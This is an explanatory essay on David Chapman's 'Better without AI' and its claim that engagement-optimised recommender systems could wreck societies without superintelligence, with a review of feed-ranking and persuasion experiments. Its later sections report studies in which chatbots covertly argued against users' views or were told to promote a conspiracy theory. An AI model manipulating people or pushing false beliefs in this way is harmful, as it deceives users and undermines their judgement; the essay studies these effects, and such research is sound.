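# David Chapman's "moronic AI apocalypse": catastrophe without superintelligence

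## What is a "moronic AI apocalypse"?

A "moronic AI apocalypse" is a disaster on the scale of a great war or a totalitarian dictatorship, caused by artificial intelligence that is not especially intelligent, conscious or hostile. It is the subject of David Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023). Chapman thinks software that people already use every day, run by ordinary companies for ordinary commercial reasons, could ruin a society. In the better-known stories of AI catastrophe, a machine outthinks its makers and then acts against them.

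His main example is the recommender system, the software that picks what each person sees on a website or app, such as the next post, the next video or the product at the top of the page. A typical system records what a person has responded to, uses that record to estimate how likely they are to respond to each item it could show, and displays the few items with the highest estimates. It then adds the new responses to the record, which slightly changes the next estimates. These responses, which include clicks, replies, shares and minutes of viewing, are called engagement, and companies train many recommender systems to increase it.

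A superintelligence, by contrast, is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A recommender system falls far short of that. It does one job, which doesn't require it to understand what a post means or check whether it is true. Chapman worries that such systems create viral ideologies that nobody designed, according to a summary from Fluidity, a podcast on which Matt Arnold reads the book aloud with Chapman's permission.

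### The author and the book

Chapman studied mathematics and then took a doctorate in AI at MIT. He writes on the page *about my sites* that he founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company, which he thinks may explain his practical bent and his lack of interest in philosophical theories in which the world is very different from how it looks. His one earlier book on AI is *Vision, Instruction, and Action*. Much of his other writing is not about AI. *Meaningness*, his main website, is a hypertext book about purpose, ethics, self and society, and the trouble people have with meaning and its absence. *In the Cells of the Eggplant* is about what he calls meta-rationality, the skill of using formal reasoning with attention to context and purpose.

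These interests carry over into Chapman's book on AI. When he describes what AI might do to a country, he dwells first on damage to people's understanding of what is going on around them.

*Better without AI* is free to read in full on its website and is also available as a paperback and a Kindle edition. The web text came before the paperback. Arnold was reading Chapman's first chapter aloud in October 2023, and Cloud Pattern Press published the 218-page paperback on 29 December.

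The book has an introduction, "Only you can stop an AI apocalypse", and five chapters. In the first chapter, Chapman asks what would make some future kind of AI "Scary". He considers the usual candidates, such as superintelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, and concludes that nobody can explain clearly what would make that kind of AI exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI is not. He thinks this confusion is harmful because it draws attention away from the systems that already exist.

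Chapman makes his core argument in the second chapter, "Apocalypse now". He contends that current AI systems are already harmful and pose apocalyptic risks even without further technical development, and he sketches several disaster scenarios.

The third chapter suggests actions for the general public, computer professionals, AI organisations and funders. Chapman wants an end to digital surveillance, and computers with security built in from the start. He also wants readers to mistrust machine learning, to refuse the ideologies that recommender systems spread, and to give AI a bad name, so that companies funding it for their image lose their reason to do so.

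The fourth chapter addresses the obvious objection that the world needs AI for medicine and other technical progress. Chapman answers that narrow systems, specialised for particular technical tasks, are probably feasible, useful and safe, so he does not oppose everything called AI, despite what the title suggests. He also argues that people could speed up science a great deal just by removing the obstacles they have put in its way. The last chapter is about what sort of future people would like.

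### "Moronic" and "moderate"

The phrase "moronic AI apocalypse" is associated with Chapman's book *Better without AI*, but the printed subtitle is *How to avert a moderate apocalypse... and create a future we would like*. Chapman's home page for the book also uses "moderate apocalypses".

"Moronic" describes the machine and "moderate" describes the damage. The two are independent, since a superintelligent AI might do limited harm and a stupid one might, with enough bad luck, kill everybody. Chapman thinks that systems without any remarkable intelligence could do damage comparable to the worst things people have done to each other, and that this is more likely than extinction.

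The words "moderate" and "moronic" can both mislead. The disasters Chapman has in mind are moderate only compared with human extinction. He claims that AI could cause a catastrophe without great intelligence, not that AI is stupid or will stay stupid. A very capable system might cause the same catastrophe in the same way.

This is separate from Chapman's low opinion of the technology itself, which he sets out in *Gradient Dissent*, a more technical companion to the book on the same website. It criticizes neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, in which a training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs come out right. Chapman calls these networks expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable and limited in what they can ever do. In one essay, he argues that programs that identify what is in a photograph get their power from checking for a vast number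 of simple, shallow patterns at once. He cites a 2015 article about a well-known illustration of the problem, in which a program that has learned to look for spots mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a big cat.

This is probably the clearest picture of what "moronic" could mean in a technical sense. The system performs well on most photographs without anything a person would call knowing what a leopard is. But the broader claim that neural networks are inherently limited in capability has held up poorly, and a reader who thought the moderate apocalypse depended on it would dismiss the book too quickly. In the introduction, Chapman attributes the danger to a combination of power and ignorance. AI systems seem "startlingly powerful", he writes, while people do not know how they work, what they can do or what their wider effects will be. More capable systems would add to the power, so Chapman's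 concern would grow unless understanding kept pace.

### How bad, and how likely

Chapman defines these disasters by size. They could be worse than what he drily calls "run-of-the-mill disasters that kill only a few million people", but they stop short of human extinction. On the home page, he describes them as reaching "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions", and at the end of the second chapter he writes that they would more likely reach the level of the twentieth century's dictatorships and genocides. The Second World War, which killed about 70 million people, falls well inside this range. Most wars and nearly all earthquakes and floods fall below it.

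The measure is a little vague because oppression is hard to convert into a number of deaths. A country that lost the ability to govern itself for two generations, with few people killed, might or might not qualify. Chapman's description of how things could go wrong suggests he would count it.

He also places these disasters between the concerns of two existing fields. He describes AI ethics as being about states and powerful corporations using present-day AI to sort individuals unfairly, especially in ways that repeat past discrimination. A program that rejects loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods would be a standard case. AI safety, he says, is about extreme scenarios in which hypothetical future technology wipes out humanity. Both descriptions are narrow (many AI safety researchers study faults in systems already in use), but they mark two ends of a scale. Chapman thinks it is easy,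 but mistaken, to dismiss the ethicists' concerns as insignificant and the safety researchers' concerns as improbable. He complains that both fields have mostly neglected the broad middle ground, and that neither has proposed much that would plausibly work.

Chapman says the dangers in the middle are more consequential than those of AI ethics and more likely than those of AI safety. The comparison with ethics is almost true by definition, since he has picked out disasters that kill millions or ruin whole countries. The comparison with safety is a claim about probability and needs support. Some support comes from the fact that smaller disasters tend to happen more often than larger ones, and that there are many more ways to damage a civilisation than to kill everyone in it. But this general pattern only ranks the two kinds of outcome. To show that a collapse caused by AI is likely enough to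 worry about, one needs a mechanism and some evidence that it operates.

Readers have noticed this gap. In chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a MetaFilter thread about the book, one commenter objected that Chapman declines to think through how likely his scenarios are, so he gives far-fetched ideas too much weight, and that he greatly underestimates how well people adapt. Another complained that the book uses "AI" too broadly, seemingly to cover web advertising, corporate behaviour and a range of social ills as well as the software.

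The complaint about breadth has some force. If "AI" includes the business decisions of the companies that use it, then "AI could wreck a society" is partly a claim about the advertising industry, and the remedy might be ordinary commercial regulation. The complaint has less force against the main example, because the recommender systems described above learn from data to predict behaviour, which fits any normal definition of AI. People did choose to train these systems for engagement, but Chapman could accept this without much loss, since his argument doesn't require the software to have chosen anything.

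### Decisions that nobody understands

The introduction opens by describing a failure in which no machine rebels. AI systems make critical decisions for reasons nobody can follow. Governments take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders. Corporations pursue strategies they cannot understand. University teaching becomes bizarre and irrelevant, and once-respected sources of information publish nonsense that is somehow persuasive.

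Chapman sees two ways the public might respond. People may sink into helplessness, feeling that little matters and no action is worth taking. Or they may revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to survive. For example, a crowd that disabled the software behind a country's electricity supply or food distribution would starve many bystanders.

People act at every step in this account. Leaders approve the policies, executives carry out the strategies, and citizens commit any violence. AI takes away their understanding of their own situation, and Chapman's central claim is that people who can no longer make sense of the world can no longer act effectively in it.

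Most citizens already find much government policy baffling, and countries carry on. Chapman's scenario seems to differ in that the officials don't understand the policies either. Officials who understand a policy can see when it is failing and change it. If they are following advice they cannot assess, from a system whose workings its own engineers cannot explain, the error may continue for a long time. How close any real government is to that condition is an empirical question, and the description in the introduction is more an illustration than a forecast.

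### Two misreadings

Chapman writes about moderate disasters, but he also thinks AI could cause human extinction. He begins the introduction by saying that AI "might end the world", then turns to what he considers more likely. In the first chapter he calls the extreme scenarios of the AI safety movement possible in principle, and in the second he explores a possible path to near-term extinction that doesn't require superintelligence.

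Chapman focuses on moderate disasters because he thinks people can do something about them, whereas no one has any idea how to prevent the extreme scenarios. This has no bearing on how probable extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept everything he says about moderate disasters and still want most of the effort to go into learning how to prevent the extreme ones. Despite his focus on smaller disasters, Chapman would shut AI down unless somebody can find a specific path to a good outcome and gain some confidence in it. By his count, people who write scenarios about future AI have come up with a few dozen reasonably plausible bad ones and none that ends well.

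A mindless system can still act, and can do harm without anyone misusing it. A recommender system constantly selects content, measures the response and selects again, for very large numbers of people at once, and it needs no intentions to do so. Chapman suspects that it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilisation.

"Mindless" is slightly stronger than Chapman's own view. He suggests treating mental characteristics as in the eye of the beholder, and therefore as mainly irrelevant to the risk, so his argument does not depend on whether machines have minds. His rhetoric does not always make this clear. A section of the second chapter is titled "At war with the machines", and in the last chapter he blames poor thinking about the future on "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" that control people's brains. Taken literally, that would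 be a story about malevolent robots, which the book is not about, according to its blurb.

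## How could an AI without a mind cause a catastrophe?

According to Chapman, a recommender system can do great damage by making a tiny choice billions of times, each time favouring whatever holds someone's attention. If the things that hold attention best also set people against one another, he argues in "Apocalypse now", the total effect could break a society.

Chapman calls the systems that do this "Mooglebook AI", a blend of the names of large technology companies. The single name covers several rival companies, presumably because their software has much the same effect on the public. One of his readers, Brigitte Gemme, suggested "Amooglebook" to include Amazon.

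The argument has seven steps:

1. Companies collect personal data about what people look at, buy and say.
2. A system learns from the data what holds attention.
3. The system promotes whatever does.
4. People adapt what they write, and eventually what they believe, to what they see.
5. New ideologies form that nobody designed.
6. Institutions lose the ability to reason and act.
7. Society collapses, or a war begins.

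Most of these steps are Chapman's. He considers databases of personal information, gathered by watching people online, a main resource for harmful AI, according to the chapter summaries in the *Fluidity* listing on Metacast, a podcast directory. He also holds that recommender systems create ideologies by accident, that AI is wearing down important institutions, and that collapse or war could follow. Step 4 is a reconstruction, since something has to connect what a system promotes with what people come to believe. The details of how an ideology forms and how a divided institution stops working are also reconstructions.

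### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people each write one post a day on a small social network. On the first day, 100 of them write something divisive and 900 write something calm. The system predicts that a calm post will get 5 replies for every 100 people who see it, and that a divisive post will get 5.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

For each person, the system takes two posts at random and shows the one with the higher prediction. Both posts are calm 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and otherwise the person sees a divisive one. So 19% of what people see on the first day is divisive, although only 10% of what people wrote is.

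Then the writers respond. Each day, a random half of them write the kind of post they saw the day before, and the other half stick to the kind they wrote last time. The number of divisive posts on the second day is the average of 100 and 190, which is 145. Repeating these steps gives:

| Day | Divisive posts written, out of 1,000 | Divisive share of posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19% |
| 2 | 145 | 27% |
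| 3 | 207 | 37% |
| 4 | 289 | 49% |
| 5 | 392 | 63% |
| 6 | 511 | 76% |

By the sixth day, most posts are divisive, though conflict is not the goal of any part of the system. The software only compares two predictions, and it would promote recipes just as readily if they got 5.5 replies. The writers may just want people to read their posts. Even the company gains very little, since replies rise only about 6%, from about 5.1 to about 5.4 per 100 views, while the divisive share of what people see quadruples.

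The result depends heavily on how the system picks posts. It always shows the post with more predicted replies, so a gap of 0.01 replies would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5. If each post's chance of appearing were instead proportional to its predicted replies, only 124 of the 1,000 posts would be divisive on the sixth day. Without the copying, the divisive share of posts shown would stay at 19%.

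The example also assumes that people never get bored of arguing. If they did, and replies to divisive posts fell below 5 per 100, the system would learn to promote calm posts, and the mix would shift back by the same mechanism. Chapman's argument therefore works only if divisive material keeps its appeal or new kinds of it keep appearing.

Similar feedback can instead make recommendations uniform. In a post on Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow relays an explanation by a data scientist, Leek, of how this happens with things like cuisines and shops. The most common choice "gets shown more, so it gets picked more", the system's confidence that people want it rises, and within a few rounds a varied catalogue "collapses onto one dominant option". In Leek's version, the winner is whatever was most popular at the start, which may well be bland. A divisive minority view would need enough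 of an advantage in engagement to overcome that head start. Experiments could test whether such views have that advantage on real feeds.

The ranking software may not be necessary. *Signal Boost* (2025), a roundup of research and tools, describes a simulated social network that went wrong without any ranking algorithm. If people cause much of the trouble themselves by choosing whom to follow and what to share, a better ranker would fix less than the example suggests.

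### Ideologies that nobody designed

Chapman uses the term "artificial ideology" for a viral belief system that recommender systems create unintentionally by selecting what spreads. He considers these ideologies a major risk from AI and warns that they may cause social collapse unless people confront them directly.

Suppose many of the people who reply to posts against a new housing development also reply to posts claiming that the local hospital hides its mistakes. Because of this overlap, the system starts showing the hospital posts to the housing protesters. It needs no explanation for why the groups overlap. Some writers notice that they now share an audience, and one of them writes a post blaming the same corrupt officials for both problems. It gets more replies than either complaint did alone, so other people add to it. After a few months, without anyone having planned it, thousands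 of residents may share a theory about who really runs the town, with its own slang.

This resembles an existing account of how culture changes. People come up with new ideas and practices (variation), learn them from one another (transmission), and keep some while dropping others (selection). *Machine culture*, an article with contributors from DeepMind and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, argues that intelligent machines are changing all three processes. Recommender algorithms alter how people learn from each other, and chatbots are a new way of passing culture on. In the hospital story, people still supply all the variation. A system that wrote its own posts could supply variation too, and test thousands of versions of the theory in an afternoon.

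A commenter in chavenet's thread thought all this rested on "an overly-online view of human behavior" and a deterministic picture of people that history doesn't support. This is a fair criticism of step 4. Most users of a social network rarely post, and someone who reads a hundred angry posts may be unmoved. People also get their politics from their families and jobs. The criticism applies less to journalists, campaigners and political staff, who often spend much of the working day on these sites. An ideology that spread mainly among them could still do a lot of harm, because so many other people depend on their work.

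### How institutions fail

Scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions until they collapse seem to Chapman "not just likely, but well under way".

He could mean something like a public health department that has to decide whether to close schools during an outbreak. Its staff have always disagreed about such decisions, but they used to accept the same figures and the same procedure for settling them. Now they are split into hostile camps that treat each other's figures as propaganda. Managers put off any decision that would start a fight, and experienced people leave. The department still has its building and budget but can no longer do its job.

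The tools an institution adopts could also damage it from within. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey about their draft paper. They argue that the design of AI systems, including language models and automated decision tools, is fundamentally incompatible with the institutions that support democracy, such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They think AI can damage these institutions even when no one misuses it. Their argument fits Chapman's worry about officials who follow advice they cannot assess, and it implies that fixing social media would not be enough.

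"Well under way" is hard to establish, though, because institutions decline for many reasons. Americans' trust in their federal government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the end of the 1970s, decades before news feeds existed. A recommender system might speed up a decline like that, or people might just have been using one while the decline continued for other reasons.

### Chapman's scenarios

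The chapter "At war with the machines" has the one-line summary "The AI apocalypse is now." The machines in this war can be dangerous without having intentions. An earlier part of the book, on agency, links to a video of white blood cells that look as if they are acting on purpose. A white blood cell has no idea what it is doing when it pursues a bacterium, but it is just as dangerous to the bacterium. Chapman thinks people who look only for humanlike agency will overlook AI that does similar harm in inhuman ways.

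The "now" in the summary refers to power that people have already handed over. Chapman writes in the blurb that AI systems are "already making major social and cultural decisions for us". The notes to the audiobook chapter also recommend an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an introduction to "recommender alignment", a term that parallels AI alignment in general. The problem is to get a recommender system to serve its users when it can measure only their responses.

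In another scenario, Chapman imagines AI that generates content as well as selecting it. Companies optimise it for engagement, it provokes people into political activism, and the activism leads to a world war. This scenario requires only a mild extrapolation from existing technology. Generating content would also speed up the process in the worked example, because the system would no longer have to wait for writers to copy each other.

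The last part of the scenario is its weak point. Political activism is common and world wars are very rare, partly because governments are good at ignoring protesters. To cause one, activists would probably have to take control of a government, or push two rival governments into commitments that neither could back out of. That has happened without AI, but a large increase in activism might raise the chance of a world war only slightly.

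Chapman (2023) thinks that disasters caused by AI's "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures" might conceivably kill everyone in the near term. Nuclear war is the most obvious way a shattered society could lead to extinction, and even that might leave survivors. Extinction would therefore require everything a moderate apocalypse requires, plus a further, less likely event.

One of the detailed scenarios is absurd, and Chapman explains in the following chapter that he made it so deliberately. This makes some sense, because if a disaster began with an ideology that no human would have thought up, an accurate prediction of it would probably sound ridiculous. But a bad forecast would sound ridiculous too, so absurdity doesn't make a scenario more credible. An absurd scenario also fits poorly with Chapman's advice to anticipate possible harms in as much detail as possible. If the details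 really are unpredictable, it would be more useful to prepare for kinds of damage, such as a government that cannot pass a budget.

Chapman also draws on "Sort by Controversial", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. Employees of an advertising start-up train a program to predict a Reddit post's votes from its title, then run it in reverse to write the most controversial titles it can. Each resulting statement seems obviously true to some people and outrageous to others, and neither side can believe that the other is sincere. The employees turn on each other over one statement, and the narrator comes to believe that another has torn a country apart.

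The program in the story only predicts votes and, like the ranker in the worked example, has no interest in the quarrel. But Alexander's characters ask for controversy, whereas a company that trains a system for engagement gets controversy only if people respond to it. In the story, a single sentence can also ruin a friendship within minutes. Chapman's argument doesn't require anything so powerful, because a feed can influence people over years.

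### Seven actions, and what they would interrupt

Chapman proposes seven actions against these risks. They match the steps of the argument roughly as follows:

| Action | Where it would interrupt the argument |
|---|---|
| End digital surveillance | Step 1: companies would have less personal data to learn from |
| Develop and mandate cybersecurity | Mostly outside the argument: intruders could not steal the data or seize the systems |
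| Mistrust machine learning | Steps 2, 3 and 6: companies and institutions would stop relying on it |
| Apply science and engineering to unsafe AI | Steps 2 and 3: engineers would learn what a system promotes, and why |
| Spurn artificial ideology | Steps 4 and 5: people would refuse to adopt or repeat it |
| Recognise that AI is probably net harmful | Steps 2 and 3: operators would shut the systems down |
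| Give AI a bad public image | Before step 2: companies would have less reason to pay for research |

Ending surveillance would probably help less than it seems. The ranker in the worked example has no data about individuals and makes the same prediction for everybody, yet divisive posts still take over. Without personal data, a system could not find the overlap between the housing protesters and the people angry at the hospital, so artificial ideologies might form more slowly. But a company could still count replies and promote the posts that got the most.

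Cybersecurity matters mainly in other disaster scenarios, in which an AI or its operators gain power by breaking into computers. Chapman says companies have so little incentive to prevent break-ins that nearly all systems are "radically insecure". Better security would also help if a conflict had already begun, by making power stations and hospitals harder to attack.

Rejecting artificial ideology is the action most available to an ordinary reader. The chapter notes on Fluidity link to Chapman's essay "Vaster Than Ideology", which is about getting AI out of your head. They also link to a statement in which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase called itself a "mission focused company" and asked its staff to keep political causes out of their work. The Coinbase example suggests that organisations can also try to resist such ideology.

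The worked example gives some idea of what resistance could achieve. If half of the people who would have copied what they saw refused to, only a quarter of the writers would copy each day. There would then be 261 divisive posts on the sixth day instead of 511, but the number would still be rising.

A bad public image might discourage an advertising company from funding AI research, but it is less likely to make the company give up its recommender systems. Those systems earn money directly by keeping people on a site long enough to see more advertisements.

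None of the seven actions is aimed at step 7. Once a country is close to civil war, or two governments are close to war with each other, better machine learning would come too late to help, and secure computers would only limit the damage. None of the actions would repair an institution that had already stopped working. The health department's staff would need to trust one another again, and switching off the software that divided them might not be enough. Companies would also still make their money from advertising, so one that lost its data and its current ranker would have a strong incentive to build another ranker.

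One reviewer found the book most promising where it resembled consumer protection. Under this approach, governments would tighten rules on data collection and treat AI-generated content as a hazard, with legal and social penalties like those for products that contain carcinogens or depend on slave labour. Consumer protection is an established field with a record of success, and people can work in it without training in AI alignment theory.

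The comparison works well for harm to users, such as a teenager who cannot stop watching videos, but less well for a moderate apocalypse, which would also ruin people who had never opened the app. In that respect a recommender system is more like a factory that pollutes a river, since a warning label for the factory's customers would not protect people downstream.

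## Do recommender systems in fact disrupt societies?

Harm to people who never open the app is the hardest part of Chapman's argument to test. The earlier parts are easier because researchers can compare what a ranking system shows people with what they would have seen without it, and can alter people's feeds for a few weeks to see whether their opinions change. They have done both several times, mostly with American users of Facebook and Twitter (now X).

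### What ranking promotes

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users over about two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

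The ranked tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores usually vary) and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random ranked tweet is angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time and more hostile to the other side about 57% of the time. With no gap, both figures would be 50%. So Twitter's ranking favoured hostile posts, but only modestly. Participants also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 standard deviations).

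Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like those they were shown, and the political tweets chosen by the ranking scored lower than the recent ones. This weakens the defence that the software simply gives people what they like. But ranking tweets by what people say they want might not help much. The researchers built a third list from the tweets each person said they valued. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

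Ranking also promotes things that have nothing to do with conflict. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared what X showed people with and without its algorithm. With the algorithm, entertainment accounts rose from 42% of posts to 52%, while political content rose only from 47% to 50%. The larger political change was in whose posts people saw, with news organisations falling from 27% of posts to 11% and political activists rising from 22% to 27%. For someone worried about whether a country can still agree on basic facts, the drop in news is probably more troubling than the small rise in politics.

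It's less clear that hostility itself attracts engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the invented social network in the previous section, where divisive posts took over because they got more replies. One possible explanation is that hostility increases some kinds of response but not others. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds, including replies and lingering on a tweet. Another is that a system may promote political posts in general, including hostile ones.

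Milli and colleagues review research which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers step by step towards extreme videos, so the findings are a reason not to blame the software too quickly.

### What feeds do to opinions and feelings

The first large experiments found no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 no detectable change in the users' political attitudes or polarization.

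Gauthier and colleagues found a reason to be careful with that result. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept the same one.

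| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The last row helps explain why. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, some people followed them, and those who later switched the algorithm off still saw the accounts they had followed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, could therefore show no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views.

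This is good evidence that a feed can move opinion, though the "switched on" column is based on about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm and may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. It is weaker evidence that feeds divide societies. The algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of people for supporting the opposing party. It shifted policy views in one direction, as a newspaper with a political slant might.

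Showing people more hostile posts can increase their affective polarization. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds. They spent the first three days of the ten-day experiment measuring what people normally saw. For the other seven, the extension moved hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feeds of one group and added such posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

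The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing about 91% of the hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 degrees, and adding about 23% more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compare the size of each change to roughly three years of the trend in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from barely above zero to more than 4 degrees.

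A defender of Chapman could argue that this took only a week, and that longer exposure would do more. But the effect can't keep growing at the same rate, because a loss of 2.5 degrees a week would exceed the whole scale within a year. It must level off somewhere, and a short experiment can't show where. The result also limits what we can expect better ranking to do quickly, because even with nearly all the hostile posts gone, people felt almost as cold towards the other party as before.

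### Facebook in Myanmar

People who connect recommender systems with mass violence most often cite Myanmar. In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission said in 2018 that prosecutors should investigate senior generals for genocide. It also described Facebook as a useful tool for spreading hatred in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective.

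Much of that criticism is about publishing and moderation. People could have posted the same material on a site with no ranking, and a company can fail to remove it without promoting it. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had amplified anti-Rohingya content to keep people on the site.

People deliberately caused much of the harm in Myanmar. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel ran a covert propaganda operation on Facebook, using fake accounts and pages that seemed to be about entertainment. UN investigators later linked a network of such pages to the army. The army had driven out around 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and around 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed.

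So ranking was not necessary for an atrocity of this kind, and nobody can rerun 2017 with a chronological feed to measure its effect. Ranking may have given the army's propaganda a larger audience and made ordinary people more willing to take part or look away. That would be a serious harm, but it differs from the story of an ideology that nobody designed. The difference may not matter much for Chapman's estimate of the danger. If ranking turned a persecution that would have killed hundreds into one that killed thousands, the additional deaths count toward that estimate whether or not a general planned the posts.

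### Chatbots that argue

Chapman also imagines AI that writes political material itself, and there is strong evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy, with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale, chatbots shifted opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

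The chatbots won largely by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been practising against AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. The accuracy of those claims made little difference, because participants could hardly tell the true ones from the false ones.

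Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Someone who joins a paid study agrees to a long argument about politics, which most people would avoid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that, over eight weeks, covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second got an ordinary chatbot, and the third got an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion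 by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

This is reassuring about chatbots that quietly slant their answers. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because the user had to bring up the policy with the chatbot, whereas a recommender system chooses the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Control over what people see can therefore matter more than skill in argument for changing minds on a large scale. This supports Chapman's choice of recommender systems, rather than chatbots, as his main example.

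In his world war scenario, people have to act as well as change their minds. The evidence that AI can get people to act is mixed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, and the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. But about four and a half months later, people who had talked to a chatbot were no more likely than others to give again.

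Passing on a belief is another kind of action, and a viral ideology depends on it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Chatbots told to promote the theory substantially raised belief in it. But they had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants then wrote, whereas chatbots that argued against the theory changed the posts a lot. If real users behave the same way, a chatbot can talk people into a false belief without making them spread it.

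In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) could find no evidence, as of November 2026, that AI was persuading people in the real world as much as it had in studies. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a successful covert campaign would try to leave no trace. Still, if campaigns had a tool that reliably moved voters by ten points, it would be hard to hide some of the surprising election results.

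### Do the experiments answer the critics?

The critic in chavenet's thread thought Chapman's view of people was too online, treated their politics as mechanical and underrated their ability to adapt. The feed experiments partly support the first complaint. Piccardi and colleagues included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among less active users. These studies therefore measured effects on people who see a lot of politics online, and an average citizen would probably change less.

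The same studies also count against the idea that a post affects everyone's politics alike. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts for everyone, including Democrats, but the change in opinion seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. The effect of the posts depended on what people already believed. Chapman can accept this more easily than the critic supposes. Artificial ideologies would still spread among people already inclined to believe them, and a society with several such groups might be worse off than one in which everyone had moved the same way.

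Adaptation is harder to judge. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their mind, and the warning gave them some protection. Corrections also reversed the conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues' chatbots had created. Both results support the critic. But a warning works only if somebody gives it, and people may have trouble adapting to a change they cannot see. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, about 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. (These answers include the control groups, whose feeds stayed the same.)

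### Effects that individual experiments cannot see

A better defense of Chapman is that every feed experiment described here changed what some individuals saw while the rest of society carried on as usual. If ranking changes society as a whole, it affects both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them won't reveal that effect.

Suppose ranking rewards politicians and journalists for picking fights, and their behaviour lowers everyone's warmth towards the other party by 10 degrees. Suppose also that using a ranked feed lowers a user's warmth by a further 2 degrees. (Both numbers are invented.) An experimenter who moves half the participants to a chronological feed will measure only the 2-degree difference, because the 10-degree drop affects everyone, including people who have never had an account.

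Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own audit. If people learn to write what the ranking promotes, the chronological feed fills with that material too, and the difference between the feeds understates the effect of ranking. Over time, ranking also influences whom people follow, which changes the chronological feed. The experiment on X found this second effect after only seven weeks.

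Effects on a whole society can also be smaller than effects on individuals. If two rival parties both use persuasive chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. Readers who tire of angry posts may leave the site, and journalists may learn to ignore whatever is spreading there. So we can't tell from the gap in the evidence which way the missing effect would go.

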